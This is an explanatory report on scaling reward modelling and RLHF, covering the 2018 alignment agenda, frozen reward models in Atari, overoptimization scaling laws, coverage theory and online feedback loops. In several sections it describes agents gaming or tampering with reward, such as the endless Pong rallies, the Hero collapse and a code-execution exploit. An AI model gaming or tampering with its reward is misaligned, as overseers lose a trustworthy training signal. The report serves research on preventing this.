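# Scaling reward modelling with online, off-policy and natural-language feedback

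## Reward modelling and the plan for scaling it

Reward modelling trains an AI agent on tasks that nobody can score with a formula. People judge examples of the agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict those judgments, and the agent learns to behave in ways the model predicts people will judge favourably. Researchers first showed that this could work affordably at scale using Atari games and simulated robots. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

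The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An *agent* interacts with an *environment* in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, and takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. In an Atari game, the points are the reward. The agent starts out pressing buttons more or less at random, and actions that tend to lead to points become more likely.

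Working out which actions led to the points is hard in itself. A game of Go has many moves but only one result, and the algorithm has to determine which moves deserve credit. This is called the credit assignment problem. Reinforcement learning algorithms handle it through large amounts of experience, often hundreds or thousands of hours.

Most useful work, unlike a game, doesn't come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions a ready-made measure with the same problem, the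 BLEU score, which is a standard automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU is a poor stand-in for actual quality, and a system that optimises it directly produces degenerate results.

A person could supply the reward by hand, but not for thousands of hours. A person could also demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, but only if people can perform it. This rules out demonstrating tasks for, say, a robot with many joints and a non-human body.

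### From judgments to rewards

Reward modelling avoids these obstacles by training two models. A reward model learns from human judgments what to achieve, and a policy then learns how to achieve it through ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.

Christiano and colleagues built this as three processes that run side by side. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward. The software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model, a neural network, trains on all the comparisons gathered so far, and its latest version supplies the policy's reward. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do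 backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function. Across their experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

They asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people gave more consistent answers that way. But a comparison is not a number, and the policy needs numbers. The bridge is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

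P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the summed rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B. The model then predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time, since exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

Only the difference between the sums matters here, too. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, however many there are, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to an average of zero and a constant spread before passing it to the policy.

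Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities fit people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A. If they pick B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the two sums is nearly three times as strong. An "equal" verdict counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that people declined to compare.

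People make mistakes at some constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, one careless click on a pair with a gap of 10 gives the model a penalty of about 10, which is large enough to distort its other predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps predictions at 95% and the penalty for a single comparison at about 3, and it changes the 73% in the example to 71%.

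The formula assumes that a person's judgement is a noisy measurement of a single quantity summed over the steps of a clip, and that it doesn't matter when in the clip a good or bad moment comes. Because each judgement covers a whole clip, the model has to infer from many comparisons which moments led to it.

Separating the reward model from the policy mainly saves human effort, since people judge a small sample and the model judges the rest. People also need only evaluate results, which leaves credit assignment to the algorithm. If training goes wrong, a developer can check separately whether the reward model has learned the wrong goal or the policy is failing to reach the right one. A better reinforcement learning algorithm can also replace the old one without people having to teach the goal again from scratch, provided the reward model remains accurate under the stronger agent, which is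 a demanding condition.

### The 2018 agenda and its assumptions

The backflip experiment succeeded on a task that a person can judge in two seconds. Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked what it would take to extend that success to tasks like software engineering or running a business. Their goal, which they called agent alignment, was to create agents that behave as their user intends. They wanted a method that would keep working for agents more capable than people, and that would add so little expense and reduce performance so little that developers would have no reason to skip it.

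Their agenda rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. As evidence, they note that most humans learn what others want, and that machine learning can already learn concepts nobody can define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, given enough labelled examples. They grant that current models do poorly on inputs unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool them, but they consider these relevant problems that do not contradict the assumption.

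Leike and colleagues also prove that a correct reward function exists wherever good behaviour is possible. Their proof defines a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its behaviour so far belongs to the set of all courses of behaviour that count as aligned. As long as that set is not empty, an agent that maximises this reward behaves well. The proof is sound but establishes little, as they more or less concede, because it leaves open whether a real network can represent that function, learn it from a practical number of judgments, and apply it correctly to new cases.

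The other assumption is that, for many tasks worth solving, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If it holds, people can train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues compare this to a problem from complexity theory, in which finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They say yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging an answer is as hard as giving one, but they think evaluation is again the easier task when the user also demands an explanation.

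The analogy is suggestive at best, because a round trip can be checked exactly and easily and a business plan cannot. A wrong answer may also be harder to spot when it comes with a persuasive explanation. For work that people cannot evaluate alone, the agenda proposes recursive reward modelling, in which agents already trained by reward modelling help people judge the next agent.

Leike and colleagues present their agenda as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modelling scales, not as a plan guaranteed to achieve alignment if carried out. Later readers sometimes forget this disclaimer. The agenda considers only one agent and one user, and leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey.

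Wei Dai objected even to that narrowing in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), which announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that the human judge may be unsafe too, because people's judgment is dependable in familiar conditions and a capable agent could quickly change those conditions in pursuit of reward. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it fell outside the paper, which addressed what he considered the hardest technical part. Dai replied that if a user's preferences make sense only within a narrow range of situations, an agent that optimises them outside that range is not aligned in any useful sense, so even the single-user problem lacks a clear definition until someone addresses the judge's safety. This seems right, but it counts more against the first assumption than against the method, because a reward model can learn a user's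 intentions only where those intentions are settled.

### Five challenges and ten approaches

Leike and colleagues expected five obstacles on the way to harder tasks.

The most straightforward challenge is the *amount of feedback*. With unlimited judgments on the right examples, a reward model could be a lookup table. In practice, feedback is limited, so success depends on how well the model generalises from the judgments it has.

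The *feedback distribution* concerns which examples people have judged. A model's predictions are meaningful only on inputs similar to its training data, and an agent in training keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged. Leike and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate in those situations too, so that the agent tries good courses of action it has never taken and avoids bad ones. They knew of no principled solution.

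*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent exploits a loophole to get more reward than the user intended. In reward gaming, the reward model gives a high score to bad behaviour and the agent finds that behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the feedback, the code, or the memory that stores the reward. For example, a flaw in the game Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory use it to raise its own score. Loopholes are hard to close without also ruling out ingenious solutions, because the two can look alike. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour, and a good reward model has to allow for such moves. Leike and colleagues thought reward gaming was possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach.

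*Unacceptable outcomes* are those an agent must not cause even once. For example, a digital assistant should never send certain emails, and a cooking robot should never reach for poisonous ingredients. The agent can't learn this by trial and error, because it has to know about these outcomes without ever having caused them.

The *reward-result gap* is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an observer would infer from what the agent does. It remains even when the reward model is correct, because rewards may be too sparse to learn from, training may stall, or the agent may explore too little to find the behaviour with the highest reward.

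Against these obstacles the agenda lists ten approaches, each with the challenges it is meant to address.

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges it should address |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | Judgments on the agent's current behaviour, collected while it trains | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | Judgments on states the agent has never visited | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
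| Existing data | Human-made video and prose, with or without added labels | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | Separate judgments on details and on the whole | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | Instructions and feedback in ordinary words | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
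| Side-constraints | Learned limits that block some actions outright | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | A deliberate search for cases where the reward model fails | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | A measure of how unsure the reward model is | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Model designs that generalise well from limited data | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |

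The argument for online feedback is that people judge the agent's behaviour as it changes. This keeps the reward model accurate on the behaviour that currently matters, and a person who notices the agent exploiting a loophole can mark it down. Early experiments had already shown agents learning to exploit frozen reward models, which nobody corrects. The claim that online feedback also helps with the amount of feedback is weaker. Leike and colleagues hoped that the agent would help decide when to ask for feedback, for instance by asking where the reward model is uncertain, and they warned that timely feedback could otherwise be too expensive.

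Online feedback can only react to things that have already happened, however large the budget. The agenda therefore proposes off-policy feedback, in which people anticipate pitfalls and label them in advance, or judge hypothetical scenarios produced by a generative model. Oddly, the agenda does not present this approach as a way to address the feedback distribution, although it describes that challenge as a need for accuracy on states the agent has never visited. Judgments on such states would seem the most direct way to meet that need. One possible reason for the omission is that the scenarios are hard to make. Leike and colleagues worried that generated video of unfamiliar situations might omit important details or make no sense to a viewer.

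They suggested describing such situations in words instead, so natural language is on the agenda partly as a way to give off-policy feedback. It also has two entries of its own, for other reasons. People explain themselves more efficiently in words than in clicks, if a system can translate the words into data that a reward model can train on. And if a model represents situations in language, and its training text covers the space of possible paragraphs densely enough, truly unfamiliar inputs might become rare. Neither condition was close to being met in 2018.

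None of the three kinds of feedback is expected to close the reward-result gap, which makes sense, since better judgments do not help an agent that fails to learn from correct ones. Together they are expected to address the other four challenges. Leike and colleagues described all ten approaches as directions to explore, so the table lists their expectations, not results.

### Online, offline and off-policy

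These words cause a good deal of confusion, partly because the agenda uses one of them in an unusual way.

*Online* and *offline* describe when data arrives. In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps acting with its current policy and learns from what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of records. Human feedback can also be online or offline. People keep giving online feedback on the agent's current behaviour during training, whereas they finish offline judgments before training begins.

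*Off-policy* usually describes which policy produced the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, uses the term for all algorithms that can learn from actions chosen by any policy other than the current one. Such algorithms often keep collecting data during training, so off-policy does not imply offline. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, warns that "batch" reinforcement learning is also ambiguous, because some writers use it for offline learning and others for learning that still gathers data in rounds. Work on language models uses the terms more loosely. According to *Appendix A Definitions* in the RLHF Book, an online textbook, people who tune language models on preferences call data "on-policy" if it comes from the same edition of the model, even from a checkpoint before any preference training, and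 "off-policy" if another language model wrote it.

The 2018 agenda uses "off-policy" for feedback on states the agent has never visited, which differs from the ordinary meaning in reinforcement learning. If an email assistant is judged on drafts that its earlier version wrote last month, those judgments are off-policy in the ordinary sense because an older policy produced the drafts, but they don't cover behaviour that has yet to occur. Feedback is off-policy in the agenda's sense if it judges an imagined email, such as one leaking a client's medical records, that no version of the assistant has ever drafted. The rest of this report uses the agenda's sense.

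So more than one of the three terms can apply at once. A team could collect judgments on imagined emails before training and never add to them, which would be offline and off-policy. It could also make this process online by inventing new emails during training, as it learns what the assistant is inclined to do.

### Where rewards come from in 2026

Reward models trained on human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that must pass tests, developers usually let the program supply the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this works only where there is a ground truth to check against. Elsewhere, many developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A language model grades the response on each criterion, and the grades are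 combined into one number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model that outputs a single score. Instead, the model under training grades responses itself, guided by rubrics, and is trained by reinforcement learning to grade better. DeepSeek says this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards in general depend strongly on the quality of the grader. This resembles the earlier dependence on the reward model. Smaller teams often collect no human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in the RLHF Book reports that many new projects rely on AI feedback or on off-the-shelf reward models, which were trained earlier on judgments of other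 models' behaviour.

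## Why a reward model trained once stops working

A reward model that a team trains once, or takes off the shelf, stays the same while the agent learning from it changes. The reward model has to extrapolate to score the agent's new behaviour, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that the model overrates.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, the resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score. It kept up extremely long rallies in which the same sequence of moves repeated.

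They explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so its clips presumably show many lost points and few won ones. A model trained on those clips could learn that missing is bad without learning what winning looks like. An agent that maximises this partial reward has no reason to end a rally.

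An experiment by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, suggests that a reward model can fail after its training stops even if that training included skilled play. They trained agents on nine Atari games using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons collected as the agents learned. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards.

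New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still being trained alongside them, even though a finished model should give a better training signal. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

Careless judging can't explain these failures, because software compared the clips and preferred whichever had earned more points in the game. The frozen models also looked respectable on an ordinary check. When tested on the behaviour of the agents they were trained with, their rewards generally tracked the true score well over stretches of 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, which is less than two seconds of play. Ibarz and colleagues trace the loopholes to this looser match, because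 an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, a model might already give some reward as the character approaches a treasure. This does no harm if the original agent always goes on to take the treasure, but a new agent might discover that it can collect the reward repeatedly by approaching, stepping back and approaching again.

Ibarz and colleagues report the collapse in only three of nine games, and their published graphs of it show one run per game. The experiment therefore establishes that a good reward model can fail in this way, but not how often. The researchers found persistent exploitation only where feedback had stopped, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily even when it continued.

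### Three forms of degeneracy

A reward model is degenerate when it no longer separates better from worse among the agent's current behaviours. This can happen in three ways, each needing different checks.

A reward model is *exploited* when the agent has found a way to game it. The sign is that predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls, as in Hero. Training looks successful if you watch only the predicted reward, so detecting exploitation requires an independent measure. In Atari games, the score provides one. For most real tasks, someone has to judge a fresh sample of the agent's work.

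A *saturated* model gives nearly the same score to every output the agent is likely to produce. It may rank the outputs correctly, but the agent learns very little from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the score of an output and the mean score of the agent's outputs for the same prompt. Suppose an agent is equally likely to give any of four answers, and one reward model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The variance is 0.125. Another model scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. The ranking is identical, but the variance is 0.00025, 500 times smaller.

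Standard reinforcement learning algorithms make an output more likely the further it scores above the agent's average. When all scores are close to the average, the changes are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. All else equal, a variance 500 times smaller makes the minimum time about eight times longer.

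In the toy example, multiplying every score by a constant would restore the spread, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The problem is harder to fix when a model's only large score differences involve outputs the agent hardly ever produces. Even if such a model is perfectly accurate, the agent can learn from it arbitrarily slowly, and the proof shows that the agent can sometimes learn faster from a far less accurate model.

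They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing high-quality reward model as the true measure of quality. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, because the researchers built it by compressing the true scores into a narrower range without changing their order. Its reward variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and true quality rose significantly more slowly under it than under less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, even training on the true reward improved quality more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models. With longer training this advantage disappeared, because true quality under an imperfect model levelled off sooner and could then decline.

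The reward model's accuracy still matters. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to make the point, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

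Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well but barely separate another's. Because training changes the policy, a fixed reward model may start out informative but give nearly equal scores once the agent produces only outputs that it rates highly. This seems a likely consequence, though their experiments compare different starting policies and do not follow the process within a single run. A narrow spread of scores on the agent's current outputs suggests this has happened if people can still see clear differences between them. If people see no differences either, the scores are accurate and there is little left to learn.

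A reward model can also be wrong outside its training data. When this happens, its accuracy holds up on examples like those people originally judged but drops on what the agent now produces. The five ordinary reward models in the same study show how large the gap can be. They differed in how many of their training comparisons used responses from the language model they were meant to train. The other comparisons used responses supplied with a public dataset.

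| Share of training prompts with comparisons from the agent's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Accuracy on the agent's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. A developer who tested these models only on the dataset would choose the one in the top row, which is the worst of the three at judging this agent. Razin and colleagues report that models that were accurate on the dataset but bad at judging the agent were poor at training agents and tended to cause reward hacking.

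Exploitation usually starts when the reward model overrates behaviour outside its training data. It is harder to notice when the model underrates a good course of action that nobody has judged, because the agent avoids it and does nothing alarming. The Pong agent's failure was closer to underrating, since its reward model had apparently never learned the value of winning a point.

### How much optimization a fixed reward model withstands

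Over-optimization is training past the point where true quality starts to fall even though the reward model's score keeps rising. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To find that point, researchers need to know true quality at many stages of training, and collecting enough human judgments to measure it would cost too much.

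Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

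They optimised either with reinforcement learning or with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model doesn't change, but the selected responses differ from its usual ones, so the procedure amounts to a new policy. Saturation doesn't affect best-of-n because it uses only the ranking of responses.

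Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt it is

KL = sum over all responses of P_new × log(P_new / P_start)

where P_start and P_new are the probabilities of a response before and after optimization. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0. Suppose a model initially gives each of two responses half the time, and after training gives one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence behaves like the square of a distance, so Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of its square root, d.

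For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed the curve

gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1 as an illustration. At d = 2 the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5. By d = 8 it is back to 1.6, and at d = 10 nothing is left. Beyond that the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from, although the proxy's score has been rising all along. In general the peak comes at d = a/(2b) and the gain vanishes at twice that distance.

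These values make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 60,000 responses gives about 10 nats, or d ≈ 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would require about 200 billion responses.

For reinforcement learning a different curve fitted better:

gain = d(a − b log d)

This curve falls more gently after its peak, and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

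Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with 60,000 responses, and the formula predicted the results well.

They interpret the two constants as different kinds of error. They associate a with random noise in the proxy's score. If the score is true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring answer is chosen partly for its noise, so the gain in quality is smaller than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions about the noise it never turns into a loss. The downturn comes from b, which they attribute mainly to failures outside the training data. For instance, longer answers might always be better among the examples that people judged, and the proxy might extend this rule to lengths at which it no longer holds.

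Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not help.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. They then tested the usual safeguard, which subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit found with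 one method is a poor guide to the limit for the other.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, which belongs to the same family as the proxies and may share some of their blind spots. It also cannot reveal cases where human judges approve of something that only looks right. Gao and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation of the reward model because their language models were not capable of it, and they expected that the curves might not hold for models that are.

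### Later tests of the curves

Some developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods do this by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. These methods do not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits them, using the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the general shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seem well supported, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

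Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that a developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, the policy cannot move far enough to use what the reward model has learned from the comparisons. If K is large, the number of comparisons becomes the limit, and moving the policy further risks over-optimization. The allowance for K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from about 2.5 to 3.6.

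Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on prompts outside the training set. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The statistical test could not distinguish √(log M) from log M at that size, but it favoured √(log M) for larger proxies with error-free labels. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

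The theory behind the rule treats the quality of each response as independent of all others, so judging one response gives no information about similar ones. A reward model is useful because this assumption is false. The rule's close fit to real reward models is therefore somewhat surprising, and it is better evidence for the rule than the derivation is. The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing about their quality, as in a dataset fixed in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave human judges, actual policy training and comparisons chosen along the way to future work.

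### Coverage

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved on average, but a reward model can fail because of a single response that was rare in the data. Theorists therefore also use a measure called coverage, which is based on the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the data. Coverage is good when the largest of these ratios is small.

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.0001 in the data and the trained policy gives it half the time. The policy then gives it 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000 times as often as it appears in the data. Among 10,000 judged responses, it would be expected to appear about once, so half of the policy's output may rest on a single judgment. If that judgment was wrong, or if the response never appeared, the reward model has little other data for scoring it.

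A modest KL divergence does not rule this out. If the policy reduces the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor, the shift in the example gives a KL divergence of only about 3.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling with 1,000 responses gives a larger divergence, 5.9 nats, but cannot make any response more than 1,000 times as likely as before.

How much coverage a method needs depends on how it keeps the policy near its starting point. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only with *global coverage*, a limit on the ratio for every possible policy. In effect, every possible response to every prompt must have some minimum probability in the data. This is infeasible for answers longer than a few words. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model needs only *local coverage*, a limit on the ratio for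 policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

The difference arises because DPO trains only on responses in its dataset. Probability can drift to a response outside the dataset without affecting the DPO loss, and Song and colleagues show that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the starting policy can be infinite. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing responses during training and the KL penalty applies to those responses, so this kind of drift immediately raises the penalty.

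The "online data" in their title means these responses, without any new human judgments. In their analysis of reinforcement learning, the reward model learns once from a fixed set of comparisons, which this report calls offline feedback. Their result explains why a policy should be trained on its own samples, but it doesn't show how much new judgments would add. They apply this result in a hybrid method that trains on comparisons as DPO does, but uses new, unlabelled responses to control the KL divergence. The method beat DPO at summarising text and on general chat benchmarks.

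Local coverage is easier to satisfy than global coverage, but it can still be poor. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded, and have to assume the ratio is reasonably small.

For tasks with many steps, the corresponding ratio compares how often the two policies reach a given situation and take a given action there, and the largest value over all steps is used. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of complete attempts with one overall judgment for each. Their upper bound on the error grows with the square root of the ratio divided by the number of attempts, so a ratio of 5,000 instead of 1 requires 5,000 times as many attempts for the same guarantee. The error also grows with the square of the number of steps,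 and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this, even with good coverage. The same dependence on coverage and length holds for pairwise comparisons.

These guarantees cover the worst case. A reworded version of a familiar answer may have almost no probability in the data, yet a reward model may still score it correctly. Ren and Xie mention looser definitions of coverage, under which a mismatch counts only if it matters for the kind of model being trained. A large ratio is best treated as a reason to check the reward model on that response.

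*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a more optimistic theoretical result for fixed data. It proves that when we pick the response a fitted reward model ranks highest, the expected loss can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons, even if no comparisons are added during training. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the best response to each prompt beats every alternative by a clear margin. It considers only responses that the starting policy could already produce. The paper also shows that exactly optimising the reward with a KL penalty limits the coverage ratio. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is half the KL divergence, no response becomes more than about 55 times as likely as under the starting policy. If the penalty is one fifth of the KL divergence, the limit is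 about 22,000 times.

These conditions explain the disagreement with the Atari results. Ibarz and colleagues had accurate labels and thousands of comparisons, but their reward models still got the timing of rewards wrong. The new agents also played through many steps, so they could reach situations that the comparisons had hardly covered. A developer rarely knows in advance whether the reward model can represent the true reward, or how many comparisons it would need to learn it.

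## Collecting feedback while the agent trains

When the agent's behaviour has changed too much for the reward model to score it well, the reward model needs new human judgments of the agent's current outputs. Collecting them during training turns reward modelling into a loop of gathering feedback and updating the model. The designers must choose how often to repeat the loop and which outputs to show people.

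### The loop in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran the loop as follows.

1. The agent learns to imitate an expert's recorded games, then plays on its own.
2. Software draws 500 pairs of clips at random from this play. Each clip lasts 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds. An annotator picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons. The agent then studies the expert's games again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
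4. The agent plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted reward. The reward model stays fixed during this stretch.
5. Software draws new pairs at random from the latest play, the annotator judges them, and the reward model trains further on all comparisons so far, old and new.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat 500 times, for 50 million steps of play.

Step 5 adds 6,300 comparisons over the whole run, at a rate that works out to roughly 50 per round at the start and 5 at the end under the published schedule. The researchers assume a person can judge 750 comparisons an hour, so one person could judge all 6,800 in about nine hours.

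The agent learns from a large store of its past experience as well as from recent play. The stored records leave out the reward, which the software computes with the latest reward model each time the agent learns from a record. If the store kept the original rewards, the agent would go on learning from errors that the annotator had already corrected.

By the last rounds, about 5 new comparisons are added to nearly 6,800 old ones, and the reward model trains on samples drawn equally from all of them. A loophole that the agent discovers late may therefore take several rounds to close. The delay is longer with human annotators, who labelled clips about every six hours, while the agent trained for about 12 rounds, or 1.2 million steps, without new judgments.

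Ibarz and colleagues also tried cutting the number of comparisons to only 1,133, and the agents still beat pure imitation in at least six of the nine games.

### Human judges and reward pits

Software annotated the clips in most of these runs, but Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of them with contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Agents trained by people did better than those trained by software in one game, Beamrider, and about as well in most others. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare.

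Careless mistakes explain part of this. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers made the software mislabel pairs at similar rates, performance fell only a little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

The rest came from annotators trying to help by rewarding behaviour that looked like a step towards the goal, a practice known as reward shaping. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

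Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, even though human judgment should have been most useful here, since software that counts points can't evaluate a clip in which none are scored. A 1.7-second clip can show a character heading towards a door but not whether it gets there, so the reward model probably learns to reward moving towards the door.

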